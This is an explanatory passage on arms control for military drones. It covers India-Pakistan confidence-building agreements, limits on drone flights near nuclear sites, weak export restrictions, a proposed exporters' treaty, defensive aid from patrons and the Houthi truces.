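Neighboring countries can agree on rules that make a stray surveillance drone harder to mistake for an attack. India and Pakistan, for example, could extend two existing agreements to drones. One, from 2005, requires them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and the other, from 1991, requires their combat aircraft to stay at least 10 kilometers from each other's airspace in peacetime. But these agreements did not prevent the fighting of May 2025, and notification does little when a government sends drones on purpose and denies it.

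Limits on the number of drones would be almost impossible to check, because soldiers and civilians buy the same models. Limits on where drones fly and what they attack are more practical. For instance, two nuclear-armed neighbors might agree to keep drones away from each other's nuclear sites and early-warning radars. Either side could detect many violations itself, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible.

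Efforts to restrict the supply of drones have a poor record. The embargo did not keep them out of Sudan, and China's clampdown in Myanmar hurt the resistance while the army kept buying them. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) argues that Turkey has ways to manage the risk that its sales will escalate conflicts. But a single exporter that refuses a sale may lose it to a competitor.

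Schwartz and colleagues want a treaty among all the major exporters, beginning with commercial drones. They admit this would be difficult, since even the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which some lawyers think already covers drones, took years of campaigning. No binding international framework for drone attacks exists yet, according to Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*.

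Outside powers could also supply defenses instead of attack drones. Calcara and colleagues conclude that a patron can restore the balance in a drone war by giving its ally air defenses, jammers and skilled crews. Jammers and short-range interceptors do not threaten a neighbor's cities, so they should cause less alarm than long-range drones, although they can also protect an advancing army.

Narrow bargains between enemies are the clearest evidence that limits can work. Examples include the Houthis' promise to spare American ships and their truce with Saudi Arabia, which held for four years. Both covered attacks that were easy to see, and in both cases the stronger side had grown tired of paying for the war.
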